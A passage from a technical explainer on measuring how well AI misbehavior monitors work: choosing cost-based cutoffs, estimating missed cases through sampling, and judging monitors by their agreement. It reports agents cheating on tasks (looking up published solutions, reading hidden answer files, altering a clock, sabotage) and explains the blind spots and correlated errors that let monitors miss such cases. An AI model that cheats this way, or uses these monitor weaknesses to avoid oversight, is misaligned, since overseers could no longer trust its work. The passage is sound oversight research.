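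A more practical approach is to calibrate the monitor on a balanced labeled set, where even a few hundred items help a lot, and then use Elkan's formula to find the cutoff. In the running example, the cutoff falls at 0.5, where the monitor switches from "no" to "yes," so nobody has to interpret scores near zero. The remaining weaknesses are that the base rate is a guess and the labeled positives may not be realistic. With labels, a team can also search directly for the cutoff that minimizes losses from errors. *Vandalism Detection in Wikipedia* (2010) found that this led to smaller losses than using the theoretical cutoff, which was consistently too low.

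If a monitor only answers yes or no, the team can use costs to choose between monitors. Suppose the base rate is 1 in 1,000, a false alarm costs $20 and a miss costs $20,000. The expected cost per item is then about $20 × (false-alarm rate + miss rate). With Hu's error rates, that is $5.50 for Qwen2.5-32B, $6.90 for Gemma and $12.80 for OLMo. Flagging everything or nothing would cost about $20 per item.

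### Should costs go in the prompt or in code?

A team can tell the monitor how bad each kind of error is and let the monitor decide, or it can ask the monitor only for a probability and apply the cutoff in code. Auto mode's instruction to "err on the side of blocking" is a loose version of the first approach.

Kudum and colleagues compared the two on code review, where a reviewer accepts or rejects a patch. They took 360 issues from Python projects, each with one AI-written patch that had passed a set of tests and one that had failed. The reviewers were DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Grok-4.3, Mistral-medium-3.5 and GPT-5.5 in Codex. The reviewers could read the issue, the patch and the surrounding code but couldn't run anything. A separate model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, acted as the monitor and scored each patch.

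In the one-prompt design, the reviewer also saw the monitor's verdict ("warning" or "clear"), the costs of the two errors and the resulting cutoff. It returned a failure probability and a decision. One version of the prompt set the two costs equal, which gives a cutoff of 50%. The other made accepting a bad patch ten times as costly as rejecting a good one, which gives a cutoff of 9.1%. In the modular design, the reviewer estimated the failure probability without seeing the costs or the monitor's verdict. Code then calibrated the estimate, combined it with the monitor's score and applied the cutoff. The researchers fitted this code on 160 issues and tested both designs on the other 200.

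The next table gives the average loss per issue at 10 to 1. Rejecting both patches always results in a loss of 1, because one of them is good.

| Reviewer | Reviewer's own decisions | Rule in code, probabilities from the 10-to-1 prompt | Rule in code, probabilities from the equal-cost prompt | Modular design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 2.55 | 2.40 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Grok | 1.37 | 1.24 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
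| Mistral | 2.48 | 2.44 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.74 | 3.53 | 1.08 | 1.00 |

Every reviewer whose prompt included the high cost did worse than if it had rejected everything. Three of the four followed the stated cutoff in 88% to 98% of cases, so bad arithmetic was not the main reason. Moving the rule to code barely helped when the probabilities came from the same prompt, but losses fell when they came from a prompt without the high cost. In a smaller matched test, the 10-to-1 prompt's warning about bad patches lowered three reviewers' average failure estimates by 7 to 10 points. When the monitor's verdict was "clear," Mistral just repeated the cutoff printed in the prompt in 37 of 80 cases.

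The paper's headline figure is that changing the costs moved individual estimates by 14 to 17 points on average. Much of that movement is noise, because repeating an identical prompt also moved estimates by 5 to 15 points. Changing the costs added only 2 to 7 points beyond that, and for DeepSeek the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

At a cost ratio of 10 to 1, the modular design reached a loss of 1.00 by rejecting every patch, as did simpler versions that used only the reviewer or only the monitor. At equal costs, the modular design accepted 58% to 68% of patches, and its mean loss was 0.073 lower than that of calibrated reviewer scores alone. But this gain comes from adding the monitor, so it isn't evidence for keeping costs out of the prompt. The one-prompt reviewers' own decisions had a mean loss of 0.83 at equal costs, compared with 0.79 for the modular design,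 and two of the four reviewers did slightly better than their modular counterparts. The experiment therefore supports keeping high costs out of the prompt, but it doesn't show much benefit when costs are equal.

The modular design rejected everything because its scores contained little information. The combined scores had a mean squared error of 0.22 to 0.23, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50% on this benchmark. The benchmark's 50% failure rate also made acceptance difficult, since a patch needed evidence of at least 10 to 1 in its favor. If only 10% of patches failed, slightly favorable evidence would have been enough. Similarly, under the cost rule, a misbehavior monitor should alert on every item when misses are serious and it can't clear anything with confidence.

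Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found a different failure. They gave ten models hard exam questions, with one point for a right answer, none for declining and a penalty for a wrong answer. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% confident. The models almost never declined, whatever the penalty, and telling them to base the decision on their confidence changed little. Applying the rule in code raised the average score of all ten at high penalties, with Gemini 3 Flash going from −0.52 to −0.17. But no model scored above zero, the score it would have gotten by never answering. Here too, moving the rule to code reduced the losses from overconfident scores but did not correct the overconfidence.

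Wang and colleagues also found that average confidence barely changed with the penalty. This is compatible with the code-review result, because individual estimates can move in both directions without changing the average, as Grok's failure estimates did under the 10-to-1 prompt.

Putting costs in the prompt has advantages. A model's decision can draw on information that its stated probability leaves out, as *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) found for medical diagnoses. Models also sometimes follow instructions about risk. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), GPT-4o declined more questions when its instructions required more confidence. A prompt can also explain that deleting a customer's only backup is worse than deleting a temporary file, which is hard to express in a table of costs.

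Training may also narrow the gap between a model's stated probabilities and its decisions. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) examines six small models that changed their probabilities when payoffs appeared and acted against the probabilities they had stated. Fine-tuning each model to keep its original estimate and choose the action that follows from it made the models substantially more consistent, including on subjects and wordings absent from training.

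For now, it is safer to keep the costs in code. A probability that doesn't depend on them can be calibrated once and reused when the costs change, and anyone can check the rule. The model can still judge severity if the team asks for that separately, for example by having it sort each action into one of four levels of possible damage, each with a cost set by the team. None of the studies above tested this design, but it would keep the useful context without asking the model to combine likelihood and severity in one number.

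### Can a catastrophe have a price?

Some losses seem impossible to price. If a monitor misses an agent helping to build a biological weapon, any dollar figure for that miss looks arbitrary or offensive. Treating the loss as infinite doesn't work, because the cutoff becomes zero and the monitor has to flag everything. Tong and colleagues recommend limiting one error rate in such cases instead of weighing the two errors against each other.

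But choosing an error rate also sets a price, just without stating it. Since the cutoff depends only on the ratio of costs, anyone can work backwards from a cutoff to the ratio:

cost of a miss / cost of a false alarm = (1 − cutoff) / cutoff

If each review costs $20, a team that ignores everything with a calibrated probability below 1% is acting as if a miss cost $1,980. The same reasoning applies to error counts. In the first section's example, lowering the cutoff from 95 to 80 added about 2.6 false alarms per additional catch, and lowering it from 80 to 60 added 19.8. A team that chooses 80 is therefore acting as if a miss cost between about $53 and $396. If the team believes a miss would cost $20,000, it should lower the cutoff or explain why it can't.

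This reply shows that a team can't avoid the tradeoff, but not how the team should weigh the errors against each other. The implied weighting may only reflect how many reviewers the company employed that month. The rule also minimizes average loss, which is a poor goal when a single loss could destroy a company or a society.

A range of costs is often enough to set the cutoff. *Minimax Classifier for Uncertain Costs* (2012) studies how to choose the classifier with the lowest worst-case cost over several possible sets of costs. A team can start by calculating its monitor's cutoff at both ends of the range. If a miss costs between $2,000 and $2 million, the cutoff is between 1% and 0.001%. A monitor with six distinct scores may have none between those cutoffs, so every cost in the range would produce the same alerts and the team wouldn't need to agree on an exact figure.

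The calculation can show that a monitor is the wrong tool for the very worst harms. If a miss costs $200 million and a review costs $20, the cutoff is a probability of one in ten million, and none of the evidence above suggests that a language model can distinguish that probability from one a thousand times higher. If few actions could cause that much damage, people can review all of them, or the company can deny the agent the access it would need to take them.

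## Labeling a small sample to estimate what was missed

Every method so far relies on an unchecked assumption, such as that the traffic is benign or that the test cases resemble real misbehavior. A team can avoid these assumptions by having people read a random sample of the items its monitor didn't flag.

Suppose a monitor reads a million agent transcripts and flags 2,000, and reviewers confirm that 300 of those contain misbehavior. The monitor's recall is about 97% if the other 998,000 contain 10 more cases, and about 3% if they contain 10,000. The alerts would look the same either way, so the team has to examine unflagged transcripts to estimate recall. Drawing a random sample of them requires no assumptions about how the monitor works, because the team itself sets each transcript's chance of selection.

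A few hundred labels are enough to expose a very bad monitor, but showing that a monitor is good takes many more. If the monitor had missed 10,000 cases, a random sample of 500 of the unflagged transcripts would contain about five of them. Later sections cover the random 5% pass-through sample OpenAI uses for its coding agents and the prevalence reports that large platforms publish.

### The rule of three

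If a share p of the unflagged transcripts are positive, the chance that n random ones contain no positives is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly

p = 3 / n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A team that reads n random transcripts and finds nothing can therefore be 95% confident that the true share is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It is the same calculation that earlier gave a minimum of 299 benign items for a 1% limit on false alarms.

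In the example, finding no positives in a sample of 3,000 unflagged transcripts means that up to 0.1% of all unflagged transcripts could be positive. That is about 1,000 misses, so recall could be as low as 300 / 1,300, or 23%.

| Unflagged transcripts read, all benign | Misses still possible | Lowest possible recall |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 9,980 | 3% |
| 3,000 | 998 | 23% |
| 10,000 | 299 | 50% |
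| 30,000 | 100 | 75% |
| 90,000 | 33 | 90% |

Showing that the monitor missed at most 100 cases takes about 30,000 labels, all of which must be benign. At five minutes each, that is 2,500 hours of reading. If reviewers find a single positive, the upper limit rises to about 158 misses and the lower limit on recall falls to 66%.

The simplest estimate of recall calculates the number of missed positives by multiplying the share of positives in the sample by the number of unflagged items, so a sample with no positives gives a recall of 100%. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, warns that this rewards people for taking small samples, which are less likely to contain a miss. In one of Webber's examples, a search has a true recall of 25%, and 3% of the documents it did not retrieve are relevant. A sample of 100 of those documents would contain no relevant ones about 5% of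 the time, giving an estimated recall of 100%.

Webber recommends starting from a mild prior assumption, using the sample to calculate which numbers of misses are plausible, and reporting the resulting range of recall. For the 3,000 benign transcripts above, this gives a lower limit of about 26% instead of 23%.

The reviewers also have to be extremely accurate. If they wrongly mark 1 benign transcript in 10,000 as positive, the estimate from a sample of 30,000 will include about 100 misses that don't exist. A second reader can catch most of these mistakes by checking every apparent positive. Overlooked positives are harder to deal with. If reviewers overlook 30% of them, as radiologists did when cancers were rare, there could still be about 143 misses even if they mark all 30,000 transcripts benign. A team can measure how often reviewers overlook positives by slipping known positives into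 the sample.

### What lawyers learned from the elusion test

Lawyers have long had the same problem. In a large lawsuit, each side has to hand over its relevant documents, which it finds among millions using keyword searches or classifiers. Elusion is the share of the discarded documents that are relevant. An elusion test estimates it by having people read a random sample of the discards.

The United States District Court for the Northern District of Illinois considered such a test in a drug-pricing dispute (*Order Establishing Production Protocol for Electronically Stored Information*, 2018). The plaintiffs wanted a sample large enough for 95% confidence and a 2% margin of error. The defendants objected to the expense but gave no evidence of it, and the court found the test reasonable and proportionate.

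These settings require about 2,399 documents, and *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes "an odd fixation" on that number among lawyers. A sample of that size is far too small for rare misbehavior. A 2% margin of error on 998,000 transcripts is about 20,000 transcripts, or 67 times as many cases as the monitor caught. Even if all 2,399 sampled transcripts were benign, recall could be as low as 19%. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) says that describing a sample by its margin of error makes people think the same margin applies to recall.

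Elusion is also easy to confuse with the miss rate. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, give an example with 500,000 documents, of which about 10,000 are relevant. Reviewers read 1,500 of the discarded documents and find 10 relevant ones, an elusion of 0.67%. Because the discard pile is so large, that rate implies about 3,290 missed documents and a recall of 67%, with a 95% confidence interval from 41% to 83%. The true uncertainty is larger because the calculation treats the 10,000 as exact, when it is also an estimate from a sample.

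A more serious weakness is that an elusion test covers only the documents nobody read. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article from a professional association for this kind of work, illustrates the problem with a hypothetical review of five million documents.

| Group | Documents | Sample | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers marked relevant | 250,000 | 500 | 450 | 225,000 |
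| Reviewers marked irrelevant | 750,000 | 500 | 200 | 300,000 |
| Nobody read | 4,000,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 80,000 |

Testing only the last group gives a recall of 250,000 / 330,000, or 76%. Testing all three groups gives a recall of 225,000 / 605,000, or 37%, because reviewers had wrongly dismissed 300,000 relevant documents. ACEDS notes that courts in two recent cases, about Uber and insulin prices, rejected plans to use an elusion test alone.

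The same thing has happened in practice. Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* describes a 2026 study in which the law firm Redgrave used 45,004 documents from an opioid archive. An elusion test estimated the recall of the human reviewers and their software at 100%, while a random sample of the whole collection put it at 64%.

Monitoring teams run the same risk with the alerts their reviewers dismiss. In the running example, reviewers dismissed 1,700 of the 2,000 alerts. If they overlook 30% of real cases, about 129 of those dismissed alerts were real, and the monitor and its reviewers together caught at most 70% of the misbehavior. Reading more unflagged transcripts would never reveal these cases, but a careful second reader would find about 23 of them by reading 300 of the dismissed alerts.

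### Spending labels where misses are likely

Most of the 998,000 unflagged transcripts are obviously harmless, so reading them at random wastes most of the effort. If the monitor gives scores, the team can divide the transcripts into bands by score and read a larger share of the suspicious ones. This is stratified sampling. The estimate adds up the bands:

estimated misses = Σ (transcripts in the band × positives found / transcripts read)

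Suppose 18,000 transcripts scored just below the cutoff and 980,000 scored lower. Reviewers read 1,500 from each band and find 7 positives in the upper band and none in the lower. Each positive in the upper band represents 12 transcripts, so the estimate is 84 misses and a recall of 78%. If the lower band contains no misses, the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from about 63% to 90%. A simple random sample would need about 80,000 labels to estimate the number of misses that precisely.

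The same labels help set the cutoff. About 0.5% of the upper band is positive, well above the 0.1% cutoff from the previous section's cost example, so the team should lower its cutoff to include that band if it can find people to read 18,000 more alerts.

Importance sampling takes this further by giving each transcript its own chance of selection. To correct for the uneven chances, each label gets a weight:

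w = chance of drawing the item in a uniform sample / actual chance of drawing it

estimated recall = Σ w over flagged positives / Σ w over all positives

If the team draws a suspicious transcript ten times as often as it would in a uniform sample, that transcript counts for a tenth as much. The best rates depend on how likely each item is to be positive, which is what the team is trying to find out. Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, therefore adjust the rates as labels come in. Their method has four steps:

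1. Use the classifier's scores as a first guess of how likely each item is to be positive.
2. Draw a small batch that favors the items whose labels would most improve the estimate. When labels are uncertain, the best rate for unflagged items is proportional to the square root of their chance of being positive, so a 1% item comes up ten times as often as a 0.01% item.
3. Have people label the batch, and update the guesses for items with similar scores.
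4. Repeat with new rates, weighting each label by the rate in force when it was drawn.

They tested this on seven datasets, including card fraud and matching product records. In one product dataset, with about 1,075 non-matches for every match, uniform sampling had at least ten times the mean squared error of the methods that favored informative items. This error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of labels, so uniform sampling would need about ten times as many labels to match those methods. Stratified sampling did just as badly there, but the version tested drew from each band in proportion to its size, which loses most of the advantage of stratifying.

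With 5,000 labels on the same data, the new method estimated precision and recall at every cutoff well enough to choose one, while the curves from uniform sampling were "essentially useless." Where positives were common, the method reduced the number of labels needed only slightly or not at all. Adapting the sampling rates also added little when the original scores were accurate, because ordinary importance sampling then did about as well.

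### When the misses have the lowest scores

These savings depend on the monitor scoring its misses higher than most benign items. A monitor that fails to recognize a kind of misbehavior will often give it a very low score, as when METR's monitor gave a 0 to the agent that altered the clock.

In the example with two bands, suppose the lower band contains 600 misses, so true recall is about 30%. There is a 40% chance that the 1,500 transcripts reviewers read from that band would include none of them, in which case the team would report a recall of 78%. If reviewers found one miss, it would count as 653 misses, and the recall estimate would drop to 29%. The estimate is right on average over many samples, but an estimate from the team's single sample can be far off.

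A guarantee that holds even for such a monitor requires reading almost as many transcripts as before. If the team finds no misses in the 1,500 transcripts from the lower band, that band could still contain 1,960. With the 84 from the upper band included, recall could be as low as 13%, compared with 23% if the team had drawn 3,000 transcripts uniformly and found them all benign. To limit the lower band to 100 misses, the team would have to read about 29,400 of its transcripts. Sampling by score gives a better estimate if the team can trust the scores, but it can't establish that they are trustworthy.

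Every transcript must have some chance of selection. Marchant and Rubinstein prove that their estimates approach the truth only if the sampling covers every item that could be positive. They also suggest mixing in uniform draws so that the labels can be used for other measurements. Uniform draws limit how much any one label can count, but the limit may be high. If only 300 of 3,000 draws are uniform, a positive that could realistically enter the sample only through those draws adds about 3,300 to the estimated number of misses. A team that finds such a positive should read more transcripts like it before trusting the estimate.

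A team can also choose transcripts using signals other than the monitor's score, such as user complaints, unusual tool use or another monitor. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend sampling across the whole range of scores to look for blind spots. They also advise hiding the classifier's verdict from reviewers at first, because reviewers may be less likely to question a document they know the classifier cleared.

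### Correcting many machine labels with a few human ones

A language model can label a hundred thousand transcripts while people label a few hundred. Its mistakes would bias an estimate based on its labels alone, but people can measure that bias on a small sample. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this idea in 2023 as prediction-powered inference, and *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) mentions a growing literature that applies it to AI evaluation. The basic estimate is

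estimated rate = machine rate on the large set − (machine rate − human rate on the small set)

Suppose the model marks 22% of 10,000 transcripts as overselling success. People and the model then both label the same 500 other transcripts. The model marks 115 and people mark 104, so the model overcounts by 2.2 percentage points. Subtracting this from 22% gives a corrected rate of 19.8%.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that this estimate is unbiased if both sets are independent random samples from the same traffic, however bad the model is. A bad model only makes it less precise. The variance is

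p(1 − p) / n + (D − (p − θ)²) / m

where n and m are the numbers of machine-labeled and human-labeled transcripts, p is the rate at which the model marks positives, θ is the true rate, and D is the share of transcripts on which the model and people disagree. If the model has 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate, and the true rate is 20%, the 500 human labels are worth about 1,170 without the model's help.

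The method can make the estimate less precise when misses are rare. Suppose 0.01% of unflagged transcripts are positive and the model has 90% recall and a false-alarm rate of 0.4%. The model disagrees with people about 40 times as often as a positive occurs, so the corrected estimate has about 40 times the variance of an estimate from the human labels alone. A later version, PPI++, avoids this by giving the machine labels less weight when they don't help. But in this case even the best weight would reduce the number of human labels needed by only about 2%.

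Most published savings in human labels come from estimating how often common events occur. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) used three inexpensive models to estimate how many headlines were misinformation. It needed 616 human labels, compared with 742 for the best alternative, but 55% of the headlines were misinformation. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) makes better use of scarce labels by restricting the model's error rates to plausible values, which introduces a slight bias. With 998,000 unflagged transcripts, a bias of 0.01 percentage points changes the estimate by about 100 misses. These methods will therefore help monitoring teams more with estimating precision or the rate of a common behavior than with estimating rare misses.

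Teams can also use the labels to track drift, since a few human labels each week help distinguish a rise in misbehavior from a harmless change in traffic. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) did this with true labels alone. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds machine labels. Its method raises an alarm when a lower limit on the average error rate since launch exceeds the original rate by more than the team tolerates. The limit is valid however often the team checks it.

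glide's *Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, a tutorial for a software library, simulates this for a chatbot that sometimes makes things up. Each week a model labels 100 conversations and people label 20 of them. The true error rate is 28%, and the team wants an alarm if it passes 30%. Over 50 weeks without any change, a fresh confidence interval each week caused four false alarms, and the new method caused none.

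The new method was slow, though. In a second simulation, the error rate began rising after week 15 and passed 30% in week 18, but the alarm came in week 38, when the rate was about 55%. This was partly because the method averages over all the weeks since launch. The tutorial also used a confidence level of only 70%, which permits up to a 30% chance of a false alarm, and a stricter level would have delayed the alarm further. If misbehavior occurs in 1 of every 1,000 transcripts, 20 human labels a week would include a positive example about once a year.

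### A stronger model may share the monitor's blind spots

A better model than the monitor could replace the human labelers. This would make 30,000 labels cheap, and the model may well be more accurate than people. In the Redgrave study, an AI tool found 88% of the relevant documents, while the human team found 64%.

If a team uses a stronger model to find the cases that a monitor missed, its estimate depends on how well the model recognizes those particular cases. Suppose the monitor caught 300 cases and missed 600. The stronger model reads every unflagged transcript, and people confirm 120 of the cases it finds. The model had 90% recall in earlier tests, so the team estimates that the monitor missed 120 / 0.9, or about 133 cases, and that the monitor's recall is 69%. But the stronger model found only 20% of the misses, because both models misclassify transcripts in which an agent gives a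 false explanation of what it did. The monitor's true recall is 33%. To discover this, the team would need human labels on transcripts that neither model flagged.

There is some evidence that models miss the same cases. In *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, Stein, Brown and colleagues (2026) examined records of agents' work (traces) from the top entry on a coding leaderboard. Its developers had given the agent answers in a hidden file, which the researchers confirmed on two tasks. GPT-5.4-mini missed both cases, GPT-5.4 found one, and Claude Opus 4.6 found both. In a separate sabotage test, every detection method they tried struggled with certain tasks. On one of these, sabotage ranked above honest work only 37% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

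Two cases of cheating are too few to show how common shared blind spots are. The models may have failed because the evidence was hard to find or missing from the traces, rather than because they reason alike. In that case, human labelers could fail too.

Letting the model help human labelers can also make the labels less independent. In the Redgrave study, an expert first marked 73 of 1,000 documents as relevant without seeing the AI's verdicts. After reading the AI's reasoning on documents he had rejected, he changed ten to relevant and six to borderline. Cameron points out that nobody knows whether the reasoning corrected the expert's mistakes or merely persuaded him, and that the researchers didn't test whether it could also lead him to reject any of the 73. A team can have people label the sample unaided first, then record every change they make after seeing the model's reasoning.

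### Searching finds examples but doesn't measure recall

Searching is a much better way to find examples of rare misbehavior than random sampling. Stein and colleagues built a search system called Meerkat for collections of traces. It groups similar traces into clusters and divides those into smaller clusters. It then gives an AI agent the traces, the clusters and a rule written in ordinary words, such as a ban on cheating. The agent scans the collection, looks more closely at suspicious clusters, and returns a score for each trace along with any sets of traces that together break the rule.

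Looking at sets of traces matters because some misuse is invisible in a single trace. One user might ask for a script that encrypts files in one conversation and for a ransom note in another. In a test with six such requests hidden among roughly 600 about biology, a monitor that read one trace at a time scored 0.01 on average precision, which summarizes precision across cutoffs and is 1 for a perfect monitor. Meerkat scored 0.14 with the same model. But an agent without the clusters also scored 0.14, and it did much better than Meerkat on the equivalent test about hacking, 0.46 against 0.10. So Meerkat's advantage over reading traces separately is clearer than the benefit of clustering.

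Meerkat also found real cheating on CyBench, a set of hacking challenges. Among 464 successful runs, the researchers confirmed 16 in which the agent had cheated, usually by looking up a published solution. An earlier investigation by a US government institute had reported four. People had to check the results because nine of the 36 runs first identified as lookups were legitimate. In another 11, the agent tried to cheat but solved the challenge properly.

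The 16 cases are 3.4% of the runs, but this isn't an estimate of how common cheating was. In a random sample, each case found represents a known number of others. Here the search agent chose where to look, so its chance of finding any given case is unknown and the cases can't be weighted that way. The number found also depends on the effort spent searching. On a hard test, GPT-5.4 ranked the harmful traces better than chance in 1 of 10 runs at its lowest reasoning setting and in 5 of 10 at its highest. Stein and colleagues warn against overclaiming prevalence from their leaderboard audit, because people reviewed only some of the suspicious traces and many traces were incomplete.

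Someone would have to read a random sample of the other 448 runs to estimate how many cases the search missed. If a random sample of 100 contained no cheating, there could still be up to 11 more cases, and the search could have found as few as 59% of all cases. The collection is small enough that people could read every run instead.

A search for missed cases gives an upper limit on the monitor's recall, and a random sample gives a lower limit. If a search of the 998,000 unflagged transcripts turns up 40 confirmed cases, recall is at most 300 / 340, or 88%, however the search chose them. The team can then set those 40 aside and sample the rest at random. It shouldn't count the 40 as part of that sample, because the search didn't find them by chance. If 30,000 transcripts sampled from the rest all turn out to be benign, up to about 100 misses could remain beyond the 40, so recall would be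 between 68% and 88%.

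## Estimating accuracy from disagreement among monitors

Bounding a monitor's miss rate can take tens of thousands of randomly sampled labels. A team that runs several monitors on the same traffic can also learn about their accuracy from how often they agree, which requires no labels. Alerts unrelated to misbehavior would overlap with other monitors' alerts only by chance, so if three monitors keep flagging the same few items out of thousands, those items probably involve misbehavior. If the monitors make their mistakes independently, the team can use the overlap to estimate each monitor's recall and false-alarm rate, as well as the base rate of misbehavior. OpenAI already uses several monitors per transcript, as a later section describes.

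Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a way to estimate observers' error rates from patient records when nobody knows the true answers. Their model assumes that, given the truth about an item, one observer's error doesn't help to predict another's. The method starts with a guess at the labels, such as the majority vote, estimates each observer's error rates from it, uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, point out that this is guaranteed only to find a local maximum, a solution that no small change improves. They calculate the error rates directly instead.

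### What the overlap between alerts reveals

Call recall minus the false-alarm rate, R − F, a monitor's strength. It is 1 for a perfect monitor and 0 for one that flags at random. If errors are independent given the truth, two monitors both flag a share b × R1 × R2 + (1 − b) × F1 × F2 of all items. If their flags were unrelated, that share would be the product of their flag rates. The difference between the two is the covariance:

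covariance = b × R1 × R2 + (1 − b) × F1 × F2 − [b × R1 + (1 − b) × F1] × [b × R2 + (1 − b) × F2]

Multiplying this out gives

covariance = b × (1 − b) × (R1 − F1) × (R2 − F2)

Suppose the base rate is 1% and monitors A, B and C have recalls of 82%, 72% and 62%, each with a false-alarm rate of 2%. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from each recall gives strengths of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. In 10,000 items, A flags 280 and B flags 270. If their flags were independent, both would flag about 8 of the same items, but they share 63. The covariance between A and B is therefore about 0.0055. It is about 0.0048 for A and C, and 0.0042 for B and C.

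Dividing the covariance of A and B by that of A and C gives the ratio of B's strength to C's, 0.7 / 0.6. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013) uses this structure to rank classifiers. But the covariances don't determine the strengths themselves. Multiplying A's two covariances and dividing by the third gives b × (1 − b) × (A's strength)², which is 0.0063 here. A base rate of 1% with a strength of 0.8 fits this value, and so does a base rate of 5% with a strength of 0.37.

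A team that doesn't know the base rate needs a third moment, which measures how all three monitors' flags vary together. For each item, count a flag as 1 and no flag as 0, subtract each monitor's flag rate, and multiply the three results. Under independence, the average over all items is

third moment = b × (1 − b) × (1 − 2b) × (strength of A) × (strength of B) × (strength of C)

Squaring this and dividing by the product of the three covariances cancels the strengths:

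(third moment)² / (product of covariances) = (1 − 2b)² / [b × (1 − b)]

In the example, the left side is 97, which means a base rate of 1%. (A rate of 99% gives the same ratio but would make the third moment negative.) A's strength is then the square root of 0.0063 / 0.0099, or 0.8. Its flag rate of 2.8% equals F + b × 0.8, so its false-alarm rate F is 2% and its recall is 82%. The only other requirement is that most monitors do better than chance, because otherwise swapping "positive" and "benign" would fit equally well.

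*Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* (Steinhardt and Liang, 2016) extends the approach from yes-or-no answers to probabilities. It also notes that two monitors aren't enough for an exact answer, and that a rare class requires more data. With 10,000 items, the sampling error of the largest covariance above is about 14% of its value, but unlabeled traffic is plentiful.

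*Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, 2014) estimates classifiers' accuracy from the rates at which they agree, and its estimates came within a few percent of the true accuracy on two real datasets. That isn't close enough for rare misbehavior, because at a 1% base rate a monitor that never raises an alert is 99% accurate.

### What happens when monitors share false alarms

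Now suppose that 1% of benign items fool all three monitors. These might be authorized security tests that look like attacks. Each monitor's false-alarm rate is still 2%, and its other false alarms remain independent. The shared ones add about 0.0096 to every covariance, more than the whole 0.0055 that real misbehavior contributes for A and B. A team that applied the formulas anyway would get these results:

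| Quantity | True value | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 1% | 1.8% |
| Recall of A | 82% | 94% |
| Recall of B | 72% | 91% |
| Recall of C | 62% | 86% |
| False-alarm rate of each monitor | 2% | About 1% |
| Precision of A's alerts | 29% | 62% |

Every estimate except the base rate makes the monitors look better than they are. Under the independence assumption, items that all three monitors flag are almost certainly positive, so the formulas count most of the shared false alarms as misbehavior.

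The team could not detect this problem from the data. Three monitors produce eight patterns of flags, whose frequencies give seven independent numbers, and the model has seven unknowns (the base rate, three recalls and three false-alarm rates). Here the model fits them exactly. A fourth monitor, D, allows a check, because under independence the covariance of A and B times that of C and D equals the covariance of A and D times that of B and C. *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues, 2015) uses such comparisons to find groups of classifiers with related errors, including among more than 100 programs that search for DNA mutations. This works best when the dependence is confined to groups. If D had a strength of 0.5 and shared the other monitors' false alarms, the two products would differ by only 2%, less than the sampling error in 10,000 items.

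The assumption is fragile because misbehavior is rare. As the base rate falls, the covariance from real misbehavior shrinks, while the covariance from shared false alarms hardly changes once most items are benign.

| Base rate | Covariance of A and B from real misbehavior | Added by shared false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.14 | 0.005 |
| 1% | 0.0055 | 0.0096 |
| 0.1% | 0.0006 | 0.0097 |

The same shared mistakes would barely matter on a balanced benchmark. At a base rate of 1%, a correlation of 0.29 between two monitors' false alarms is enough to double the monitors' covariance, and at a base rate of 0.1%, a correlation of 0.03 is enough.

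Shared misses are even harder to notice. Suppose half of the positives look harmless to all three monitors, which flag them no more often than benign items. The flags then follow the same pattern as if those positives were benign, so the formulas would give a base rate of 0.5% and a recall of 82% for A, when its true recall is 42%. No analysis of the flags alone could correct this, however many monitors there were. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) notes that logical consistency can never reveal that classifiers are wrong when they agree.

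### How correlated are language models' errors?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies.

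A yes-or-no monitor can give only one wrong answer, so estimating accuracy from disagreement depends on whether monitors err on the same items. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine models from seven families, which judged whether one sentence follows from another. A majority vote was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% if the models' errors had been independent after accounting for item difficulty. Dawid and Skene's method and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of that gap. When all nine models agreed, they were right 91% of the time.

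Some of the errors that the nine models shared may instead be faults in the labels. Kohli used the majority answer of 100 people as the truth and deliberately included many items on which people disagreed.

Two later studies used other tasks. *SynthAVE* (2026) examined 21 combinations of model and prompt on product data, and Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses. The last column of the table shows the result of applying the earlier formula for clustered samples to the judges.

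| Judges | Average correlation of errors | Equivalent number of independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli: nine models | 0.39 | 2.2 |
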